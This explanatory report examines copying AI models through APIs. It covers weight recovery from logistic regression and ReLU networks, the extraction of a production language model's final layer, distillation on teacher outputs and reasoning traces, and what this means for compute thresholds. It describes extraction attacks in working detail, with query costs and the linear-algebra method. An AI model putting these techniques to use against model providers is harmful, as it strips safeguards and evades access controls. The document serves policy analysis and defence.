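# Copying AI capabilities through an API, and whether compute or capability thresholds can track who holds dangerous ones

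## What is being copied, and what are the thresholds supposed to track?

A large language model is a program that writes text, and nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most companies with leading models keep the weights secret and sell access to the models instead. A customer sends a prompt through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests of another. The model runs on the company's servers and sends back an answer.

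Developers can train their own models on the answers another company's model gives through an API, and US companies have reported large campaigns to do so. This matters for AI regulation as well as commercially, because several rules identify potentially dangerous models by how much computation went into training them, or by what they can do when their developer tests them. A developer that acquires an ability by copying may have done little of that computation and none of that testing.

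### Holding the weights and having access

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines for any purpose. They can also alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing harmful requests, and nobody can take the weights back. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the release of weights irreversible for this reason, and contrast it with controlled access, which lets the developer keep moderating use.

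API access, or query access, gives much less. The provider sees every prompt and can filter the answer, limit the number of queries or close the account. Some safeguards are built into the weights, as when a model is trained to refuse certain requests. Others, such as output filters, monitoring and account controls, run separately on the provider's servers.

An API returns at least the text of the model's answer, and some have also returned some of the probabilities behind it. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before picking each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the logarithm of the probability of each token in the answer, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. For example, if a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with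 "Canberra", the probabilities might also show that Sydney came second with 6% and Melbourne third with 1%. A copier learns more from each query with this information than from the text alone. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that many providers have since restricted the option because of the risk of extraction.

Recent models also write out a reasoning trace, their step-by-step working, before the final answer, but providers tend to hide it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, customers pay for the reasoning tokens but cannot see them, though they can ask for a summary. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a similar policy. A separate model writes the summary, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text by default.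 Some of Anthropic's models may also refuse prompts that try to get them to include their reasoning in the answer. Someone copying these models through the official API therefore gets the final answers and, at most, a summary of the reasoning.

### What a copier can aim for

Model extraction is any method that rebuilds all or part of a model from its answers to queries. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The copier writes a set of prompts, sends them to the target model within a query budget, and records the answers. The copier then trains a second model on the pairs of prompts and answers, adjusting its weights to bring its answers closer to the target's.

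Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. Distillation began as a way to compress models, and early versions trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities. With language models, as Libon and colleagues describe, it typically means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training of an existing model on prompts paired with the teacher's text. The student therefore usually starts with substantial ability of its own, which makes it harder to tell afterwards how much came from the teacher.

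Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Unauthorised distillation is the same procedure in breach of the provider's terms or access limits. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that it can reproduce a model's core abilities without the accompanying safety measures. The brief reports no experiments, and the Forum's members have a commercial interest in the matter. But part of the warning holds without experiments, because a successful copier gets the student model's weights while the teacher model's output filters and account monitoring stay on the provider's servers. Only experiments can show whether the student also learns the teacher's tendency to refuse.

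"Copying a model" can mean different things. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) drew distinctions that later work has mostly kept.

The most literal way to copy a model is to recover its weights. Even unlimited queries cannot fully determine the weights of the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues studied. If one doubles the weights leading into a neuron and halves those leading out, the network behaves the same, so a copier cannot tell from its answers which version the provider is running. The strictest goal that makes sense is functional equivalence, which means that the copy gives the same output as the original on every input.

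A looser aim is fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same output as the original, including when the original is wrong. To measure it, researchers must choose a set of inputs and a way to decide whether two outputs match. Jagielski and colleagues studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and counted how often the copy and the original chose the same category.

The copier may instead care only about task accuracy, meaning how often the copy gives the right answer, whether or not the original would have. Jagielski and colleagues rank this as the easiest goal because the copy doesn't need to reproduce the original's errors. They also point out that fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the original is imperfect.

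A ten-question multiple-choice test shows how much a copy's agreement with its teacher can differ from its accuracy. Suppose the teacher gets questions 1 to 6 right and 7 to 10 wrong. Copy A gives the teacher's answer every time, so it agrees on all ten questions and gets six right. Copy B gets all ten right but agrees with the teacher on only six. Copy C gets 1 to 4 wrong and 5 to 10 right, so it has the same score as the teacher but agrees with it on only two questions.

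| | Right answers (task accuracy) | Same answer as the teacher (fidelity) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6 of 10 | – |
| Copy A | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Copy B | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Copy C | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Copy C has the teacher's exact score and agrees with it on two questions. Copy B is the better model but the worse replica. If the teacher gets a share *a* of the questions right and the copy gets a share *b* right, their agreement must lie between *a* + *b* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *b*|. Two models that each score 95% must therefore agree on at least 90% of the questions, so the distinction between a good model and a good replica matters most on hard tasks that the teacher often fails.

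High fidelity is hard to achieve even when the copier has all of the original's training data and training settings. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study that assumed this access, and the copy still matched the original at most 93.4% of the time.

Which measure matters depends on what the copier wants. Someone looking for inputs that will fool the original model needs fidelity, because a weakness found in the copy is then more likely to exist in the original. Someone who wants a model that can write working attack code needs accuracy on that task and has no reason to care whether the code resembles the teacher's. For the question of who holds dangerous abilities, then, a low fidelity score is weak reassurance. (Fidelity is also awkward to define for long answers, since two correct proofs can differ in every line.)

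### Training compute, and why regulators use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a fractional part. For standard language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters, for this purpose, are the weights. The 6 comes from counting what happens to one weight as the model processes one token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights on any given token, and for those only that fraction counts.)

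Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. The training run would therefore occupy about 33,000 A100s for a week, and more in practice, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

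A compute threshold is a rule that applies once training compute passes a set figure, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act. A capability threshold applies once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as break into well-defended computer systems without human help.

The capability threshold is closer to what regulators worry about, and Heim and Koessler concede this even though they favour compute thresholds. On their account, compute correlates with loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is strong, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

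Heim and Koessler still support using compute, mostly for practical reasons. Developers can test a model's capabilities only once it exists, and by then someone could steal its weights. But because a frontier run costs millions of dollars, a developer must decide on the number of parameters and tokens beforehand, and can therefore estimate the compute. This lets a regulator ask for notification and strong security before training begins. Cloud companies can check the estimate from chip usage without seeing the model or its data. A compute threshold also helps to exclude small firms, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million in rented chips, at what they call an optimistic rental price. They propose compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would then face capability tests, and the results would determine which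 protective measures the developer has to take.

They also argue that compute is hard to game, since a developer who trains with less of it will generally get a weaker model. They limit this argument to a given architecture and training algorithm. Distillation makes that condition less likely to hold, because the student model's training data come from a model produced by someone else's very large training run.

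Suppose a copier collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each and fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on them once. By the same rule of thumb, that takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little over two weeks on a single A100 at rated speed. This is about one fifteen-thousandth of the compute in the model's original training, and it excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Heim and Koessler recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the count altogether, because it usually adds around 1% and downstream developers repeat it constantly. This seems sensible for ordinary adjustments to a model, but less obviously so if the fine-tuning data carry over abilities from a much stronger one. The calculation doesn't measure how much ability a million answers would carry over.

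### First creators and later holders

Both sorts of threshold attach to a developer, either one that trains a large model or one that tests its own. The worry is that copying could hand the same ability to someone who did neither. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* — 

a 2026 economic analysis — starts from the premise that smaller firms can reach reasonably high quality by this route at much lower cost. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for training thresholds to work: advanced models must need large clusters of chips that someone monitors, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must be harmless. Distillation bears on the second condition. If a small run on a strong teacher's answers can produce a dangerous student, the condition fails, however well governments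 monitor the large clusters.

That would not make the thresholds useless, because a student model needs a teacher model to copy. If building the first model with a given ability takes an enormous training run, a compute threshold will cover its developer. So it helps to separate the question of who first creates a dangerous capability from the question of who holds it a year later.

Pilz and colleagues explain why the answers differ with a simple model that does not depend on copying. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so a given sum of money buys more performance over time. In what they call the access effect, the price of any fixed level of performance falls and more groups can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In the performance effect, the same improvements let the biggest spenders achieve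 higher performance than before. They therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else follows as costs fall.

Pilz and colleagues argue that oversight of the largest developers deals with the most severe risks "at least for a time". How long depends on the capability lag, the months between one group's model reaching a level of performance and another group's model reaching it. Governments and developers can use those months to test the first model, warn the people at risk and build defences. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes the compatible view that compute thresholds remain a useful pre-screen at the training stage but do not govern what happens once the model exists.

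Capabilities spread as training gets cheaper, and copying through an API would add a second route. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ability would take twelve months to reach a second group through cheaper training, and that copying cuts this to three. The compute threshold would identify the first creator just as reliably, but defenders would have three months to prepare instead of twelve.

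## Can a model's weights be recovered from its answers?

The most complete way to copy a model would be to work out its weights from its answers. The copier would then have the original model, with all its abilities, after almost no training. This is easy for very simple models, but researchers have recovered only a single layer of commercial language models.

### Solving for a simple model

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) began with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant β to get a total *t*, and converts *t* into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Anyone who sees *p* can calculate *t*, because *t* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each answer gives the copier one linear equation in the *d* weights and β, and *d* +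 1 independent equations are enough to solve for them.

Take an invented lending model with two inputs, income *x*₁ and debt *x*₂, on some convenient scale. Three queries reveal it completely:

| Income | Debt | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | β = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ + β = 1, so *w*₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.018 | −4 | *w*₂ + β = −4, so *w*₂ = −3 |

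The copier now knows that *t* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 1 and can compute the model's answer to any application. The number of queries needed to copy the model depends only on its number of inputs, even if the lender trained it on a million past loans.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, to extract the logistic regressions they tested. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. They also trained two models in their own accounts on Amazon's commercial service, then extracted them with 650 and 1,485 queries, each in under three minutes.

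The method depends on the copier seeing probabilities. If the lending model returned only "approve" or "refuse", each answer would show only which side of a dividing line an application fell on, and the copier would have to search for the line. With labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for some types of model.

A neural network's weights are harder to recover because its equations are not linear. Tramèr and colleagues queried a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters and trained a second network to match its answers. After 11,125 queries, the two agreed on more than 99.9% of inputs. This kind of training can produce a close match without finding the original weights.

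### Why depth makes exact recovery hard

Jagielski and colleagues directly recovered the weights of networks with one hidden layer of neurons between input and output. The neurons were ReLUs, a common type that outputs zero until its weighted input passes zero and then rises in a straight line. The network's output therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, one for each neuron. The copier can calculate the weights leading into a neuron from the change in slope across its crease, except for the scaling that no query can reveal. After recovering this first layer of weights, the copier can find the second by solving linear equations.

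Copying a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. For a network with 100,000 parameters, the attack took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed on two images. The trained copies mentioned earlier reached only about 93% fidelity because of chance differences between training runs. Solving for the weights avoids those differences but requires very precise outputs, so a provider can defeat this version of the attack by slightly perturbing the probabilities or returning only the label.

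Deeper networks are harder to recover because creases from all the layers appear together, and the copier must work out which layer each belongs to. The copier can set the inputs to first-layer neurons freely, but can influence later neurons only through the layers in between. Small errors in the first layer's recovered weights also distort every measurement of the second, and the errors grow with each layer.

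Even a shallow network can be practically impossible to extract in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. If such a network has ten inputs with 256 possible values each, and outputs a nonzero value for only one combination, finding that combination could take about 256¹⁰ (roughly 10²⁴) queries.

Later researchers extended direct recovery to deeper ReLU networks, but they disagree about how well it scales. One group claimed in 2025 that recovery takes polynomial time even when the API returns only labels, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) reply in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that finding an input at which a neuron switches on gets exponentially harder with depth. They propose a method that reduces this problem by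 using interactions between layers.

None of these methods work on commercial language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons. The methods change inputs by tiny amounts, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Language models also use other kinds of neuron and more complicated components, return less precise outputs, and are orders of magnitude larger.

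### Recovering the final layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues started from the other end of the network. Before it picks a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state, and *h* is the model's hidden dimension. The final layer is a matrix **W** with one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary and *h* columns. Multiplying the hidden state **g** by this matrix gives a score for every token:

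**z** = **Wg**

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension. In LLaMA-65B, an open-weight model from Meta, the vocabulary size *l* is 32,000 and the hidden dimension *h* is 8,192. Each list of scores therefore has 32,000 entries, but all the lists the model can produce lie in a space of at most 8,192 dimensions.

A model with three tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows why. Let the rows of **W** be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that the third score is always the sum of the first two. The copier sends three prompts and sees only the scores:

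| Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4) |

The last list of scores is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt the copier sends will also return a combination of those two lists, which shows that the hidden dimension is two.

In general, the copier puts the scores from *n* prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix **Q** = **WH**, where the columns of **H** are the hidden states. The rank of **Q**, the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others, cannot exceed *h*. It reaches *h* once the copier has sent enough varied prompts, provided that **W** has rank *h*. In practice, rounding errors obscure the rank, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how far the data extend in each independent direction. These measurements,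 called singular values, drop sharply after the *h*-th.

The same answers also reveal **W**, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. In the small example, the first two lists of scores form a matrix **WG**, where **G** has the two hidden states as its columns. The copier cannot separate **W** from **G**, because a model with final layer **WG** and hidden states **G**⁻¹**g** would give identical scores.

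Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models and got the dimension right to within one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757. With OpenAI's permission, they then tested it on five of the company's commercial models, and OpenAI confirmed the dimensions they found.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Query cost of finding it | Query cost of the final layer |
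|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the full layer only for ada and babbage, and estimated the cost for the other three to avoid exposing the weights.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently made the same argument in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only push the estimate up. The preference for powers of two is weak evidence,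 since babbage-002's dimension is 1,536, which is not one.

The final layer of LLaMA-65B has 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million parameters, or about 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. The unknown *h* × *h* matrix leaves 67 million numbers undetermined, so the attack determines about 0.3% of the model. The final layer tends to be a larger share of smaller models. In LLaMA-7B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096, it is about 1.9% of the parameters.

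Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences from learning this layer by itself. They wanted to show that an outsider could extract any precise parameters at all from a commercial language model, and they did. Finlayson and colleagues consider the leak useful, because the space of possible scores works as a fingerprint. Customers could use it to detect that a provider had quietly changed its model or was reselling someone else's open-weight model. The fingerprint would be little help in detecting distillation, though, since the student normally has its own final layer.

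Both attacks relied on an API option that lets customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their results, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) estimates a model's hidden dimension, depth and parameter count without using that option, but it doesn't recover any weights. Accurate estimates take around 400 billion tokens for a typical target and cost 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack.

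### Below the final layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond one layer, because the earlier layers are not linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) gives another reason, which is that very different inner layers can produce identical outputs. In Khilar's toy model, one inner matrix has 2,048 weights, and 1,792 of its degrees of freedom (87.5%) have no effect on any output. That proportion follows from how Khilar built the toy, in which the inputs to the matrix vary in only 8 of 64 dimensions, so it is weak evidence about the proportion in a real model.

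The ambiguity prevents anyone from identifying the original inner weights, but a copier could use any functionally equivalent version, meaning one that gives the same outputs. The obstacle is that nobody has published a practical way to find such a version for a large language model.

Some 2026 papers study how to recover weights from components inside transformers, the standard design for language models. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports recovering the directions of the first-layer weights in feed-forward blocks, a component that transformers repeat many times. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) also targets these blocks, but its attacker feeds numbers directly into a single block and reads the output. An API customer can do neither, because other layers process the input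 before it reaches the block and the output after it leaves. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses attention, another component, in a setting it calls somewhat simplified. No public study appears to have recovered a frontier model's weights from its answers.

### Learning the behaviour without the weights

A copier might not need the weights if another program could reproduce the model's outputs. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that this can be done using only text for a certain class of models.

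To define the class, they treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of *T* tokens. Each point in the sequence has a table with a column for every possible beginning and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation given that beginning. The model has rank *S* if none of these tables has a rank above *S*. In other words, *S* numbers summarise everything about the beginning that affects what comes next, and the probabilities of the continuations depend linearly on those numbers.

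Liu and Moitra's copier can submit any beginning and receive a random continuation. For a model of rank *S* with a vocabulary of *O* tokens and sequences of length *T*, the number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in *S*, *O*, *T* and 1/η, where η is the error the copier will tolerate. With probability at least 1 − η, the probabilities that the copy and the original assign to any set of sequences differ by at most η. The main difficulty in the proof is that small errors at each token can compound over a long sequence. Their algorithm prevents this by solving an optimisation problem at each step to correct the copy's predictions.

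The query assumption is fairly realistic, but the rank assumption fits modern models poorly. Suppose a model can repeat any string of 100 binary digits, getting each digit right 99% of the time. The table for that task alone has rank 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which makes a bound polynomial in *S* useless.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, use a more plausible assumption. They require only that a low-rank table approximates the logarithms of the model's next-token probabilities, which they say matches what researchers observe in real language models. This makes a large difference in the string example, where the table of logarithms has rank at most 101 if each column pairs a partial continuation with a possible next digit. But the copier in their theorem sees the scores behind the text, and providers have been restricting access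 to that kind of information.

The result that needs only text assumes an unrealistically simple model, and the attack on a more realistic model requires additional information. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs add to the threat that distillation already poses. Recovering 0.4% of a model's weights adds very little for someone who wants its abilities. Training a student on the teacher's text requires no scores or assumption about rank, but it doesn't guarantee how much ability the student will gain.

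## How much of a teacher's ability does training on its outputs transfer?

The same basic method of training on a teacher's outputs can bring a student within a few points of its teacher's score or leave it no better than before. The result depends on the task, what the teacher's text contains, and how capable the student already was.

### From prompts to a trained student

A copier begins by collecting prompts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the fully open language model Olmo 3, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that typical datasets contain around a million prompts and that finding good ones is often the hardest part.

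After collecting the teacher's answers, and any reasoning traces the API returns, the copier filters them. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) put 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, to a Google Gemini model that still showed its reasoning at the time. They removed failed queries, badly formatted questions, and every question that either of two Qwen models (open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba) could already answer, because such questions were probably too easy to teach much. From the remaining 24,496 they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. Where a program can check the answers, developers often add rejection sampling, generating several answers and keeping only the good ones.

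The next step is supervised fine-tuning. The student reads a prompt and part of the teacher's response, and predicts the next token. If it gives probability *q* to the token the teacher wrote, the penalty is −ln *q*, which is 4.6 when *q* is 1% and 0.7 when *q* is 50%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over all the responses.

Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries tasks and earns a reward for success. Lambert's earlier Interconnects article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), points out that this stage has to use the student's own attempts, and that generating them takes most of the computation. A copier cannot collect these attempts from the teacher. Many of the experiments below leave this stage out, so they measure what the teacher's text alone can transfer. A developer who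 continued with reinforcement learning would probably produce a more capable student.

### What the original method used

The early form of distillation, which used all of the teacher's probabilities, comes from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who introduced it in 2015 for image classifiers. They first softened the probabilities with a setting called temperature, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) recounts. If the teacher gives option *v* a score of *z*ᵥ, its softened probability is

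*p*ᵥ = exp(*z*ᵥ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ/τ)

and the student minimises −Σᵥ *p*ᵥ ln *q*ᵥ, where *q*ᵥ is its own probability for that option. A temperature τ above 1 makes the unlikely options more visible. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, setting τ to 2 raises Sydney from 6% to 19% and Melbourne from 1% to 8%.

A student trained only on text gets one draw from the unsoftened distribution per completion. It would need about 17 completions of the same sentence, on average, for Sydney to appear once. With enough samples at τ = 1, the average penalty for text-only training equals the penalty in Hinton's formula, so both methods train the student towards the same target, but text carries much less information per query. Lambert's earlier article says that Hinton's method is impossible through an API because providers do not expose the necessary probabilities.

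### Copying a classifier

The loss of information mattered little in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019). BERT was a publicly released Google language model that companies fine-tuned to classify or search text. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned their own versions for four tasks to serve as targets. They then trained copies, also starting from the public BERT, without the targets' training data. They built some queries from random words and others from Wikipedia text.

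| Task | Queries | Target's score | Copy trained on random words | Copy trained on Wikipedia text | Wikipedia copy's agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 67,349 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 9,427 | 76.1 | – | 66.8 | 72.5 |
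| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | 76.1 | – | 72.7 | 84.7 |

(Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the passage task, where an answer gets partial credit for overlapping words.)

The copies did well even on queries that meant nothing to a human reader. The yes-or-no task was the hardest to copy. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%, so the first copy had learned little, and closing most of the gap took 50 times as many queries. Returning labels without probabilities hardly protected the targets, lowering the Wikipedia copies' scores by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

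Fidelity was lower on unfamiliar inputs. In the passage task, the copy trained on Wikipedia-based queries scored only 59.2 for agreement with the target on new queries of the same kind. However, Krishna and colleagues also trained five versions of the target that differed only in their random starting point, and these scored just 53.0 for agreement with one another on such queries. The target's answer to a garbled question is largely a matter of chance, and the copy matched those answers slightly better than an independently trained version of the target would.

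This was a favourable case for the copier. The target got its general command of language from the public BERT, which the copier already had, so only the narrow skill added in fine-tuning had to transfer.

### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

By 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that these models came close to its quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

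In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Starting with a larger model raised their scores, but training on more conversations didn't.

The students had mostly learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's outputs and 81% of the time afterward. ChatGPT used a list again in 83% of second answers to these questions. Nearly all of the students' answers took on an authoritative tone. The students also became less likely to produce toxic text, because they learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge often missed the factual errors in the students'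 confident prose.

Gudibande and colleagues then tried a narrower target. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, and trained separate student models on them.

| Model | Natural Questions score before training | After broad conversations | After 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
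| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The targeted examples closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one, while the broad conversations widened it. So the paper's pessimistic conclusion applies to using a modest amount of text to copy everything ChatGPT could do. Gudibande and colleagues say training for one behaviour is far more feasible, and they acknowledge that they tried only simple ways of collecting data and no reinforcement learning.

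### Learning from reasoning traces

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported much larger gains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used RL to train R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, and then fine-tuned smaller open-weight Qwen2.5 and Llama models on 800,000 samples of R1's output. About 600,000 of these samples were reasoning problems, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek did not use RL on the smaller models.

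DeepSeek owned the teacher and could see all of its reasoning, but the students were trained only on text, so an outsider with the same traces could have trained them too. The table below covers AIME (a US school mathematics competition), MATH-500 (other competition problems), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and two measures of programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
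|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1,205 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1,481 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1,633 |
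| Qwen 32B with RL, no distillation | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | – |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on the mathematics tests but reached only about a quarter of R1's score on LiveCodeBench. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

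The row for RL without distillation is the most informative comparison. DeepSeek trained the 32B base model by RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. The resulting model scored 25.6 points below the distilled student on AIME and 17 points below it on LiveCodeBench. A plausible reason is that RL can reinforce a solution only after the model has found it, whereas a teacher's trace supplies the whole solution. DeepSeek tested only one RL recipe at this size, so a better one might narrow the gap. DeepSeek also cautions that progress beyond existing models may still need stronger base models and more RL.

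DeepSeek adds that students trained on good teacher outputs consistently outperformed models trained on human-written data. It says this agrees with the findings of Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who studied scaling laws for distillation.

Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a strong student may need few reasoning traces from its teacher. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples raised its score from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They then lengthened the student's reasoning by preventing it from ending and inserting the word "Wait", which raised the AIME score to 56.7%, compared with 60.0% for the Gemini teacher. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the student was one problem behind its teacher, a difference that could easily be luck.

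The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over training on the selected 1,000, while picking 1,000 by simpler methods gave much worse results. More data from a better teacher still helped. The student model Bespoke-32B scored 63.3% on AIME after training on 17,000 examples, and DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 72.6% after training on 800,000.

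A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. Lambert reports that OpenThoughts and Olmo, two leading open projects that publish their reasoning data, have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. He wrote earlier that outputs from some teachers make students worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

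### Why the results of 2023 and 2025 differ

Reasoning traces are the most obvious difference. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it can carry at most about 10 bits. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of mathematics competitions from 2024, and the student can learn something from each token. ChatGPT's conversations in 2023 contained explanations, but not long records of trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again.

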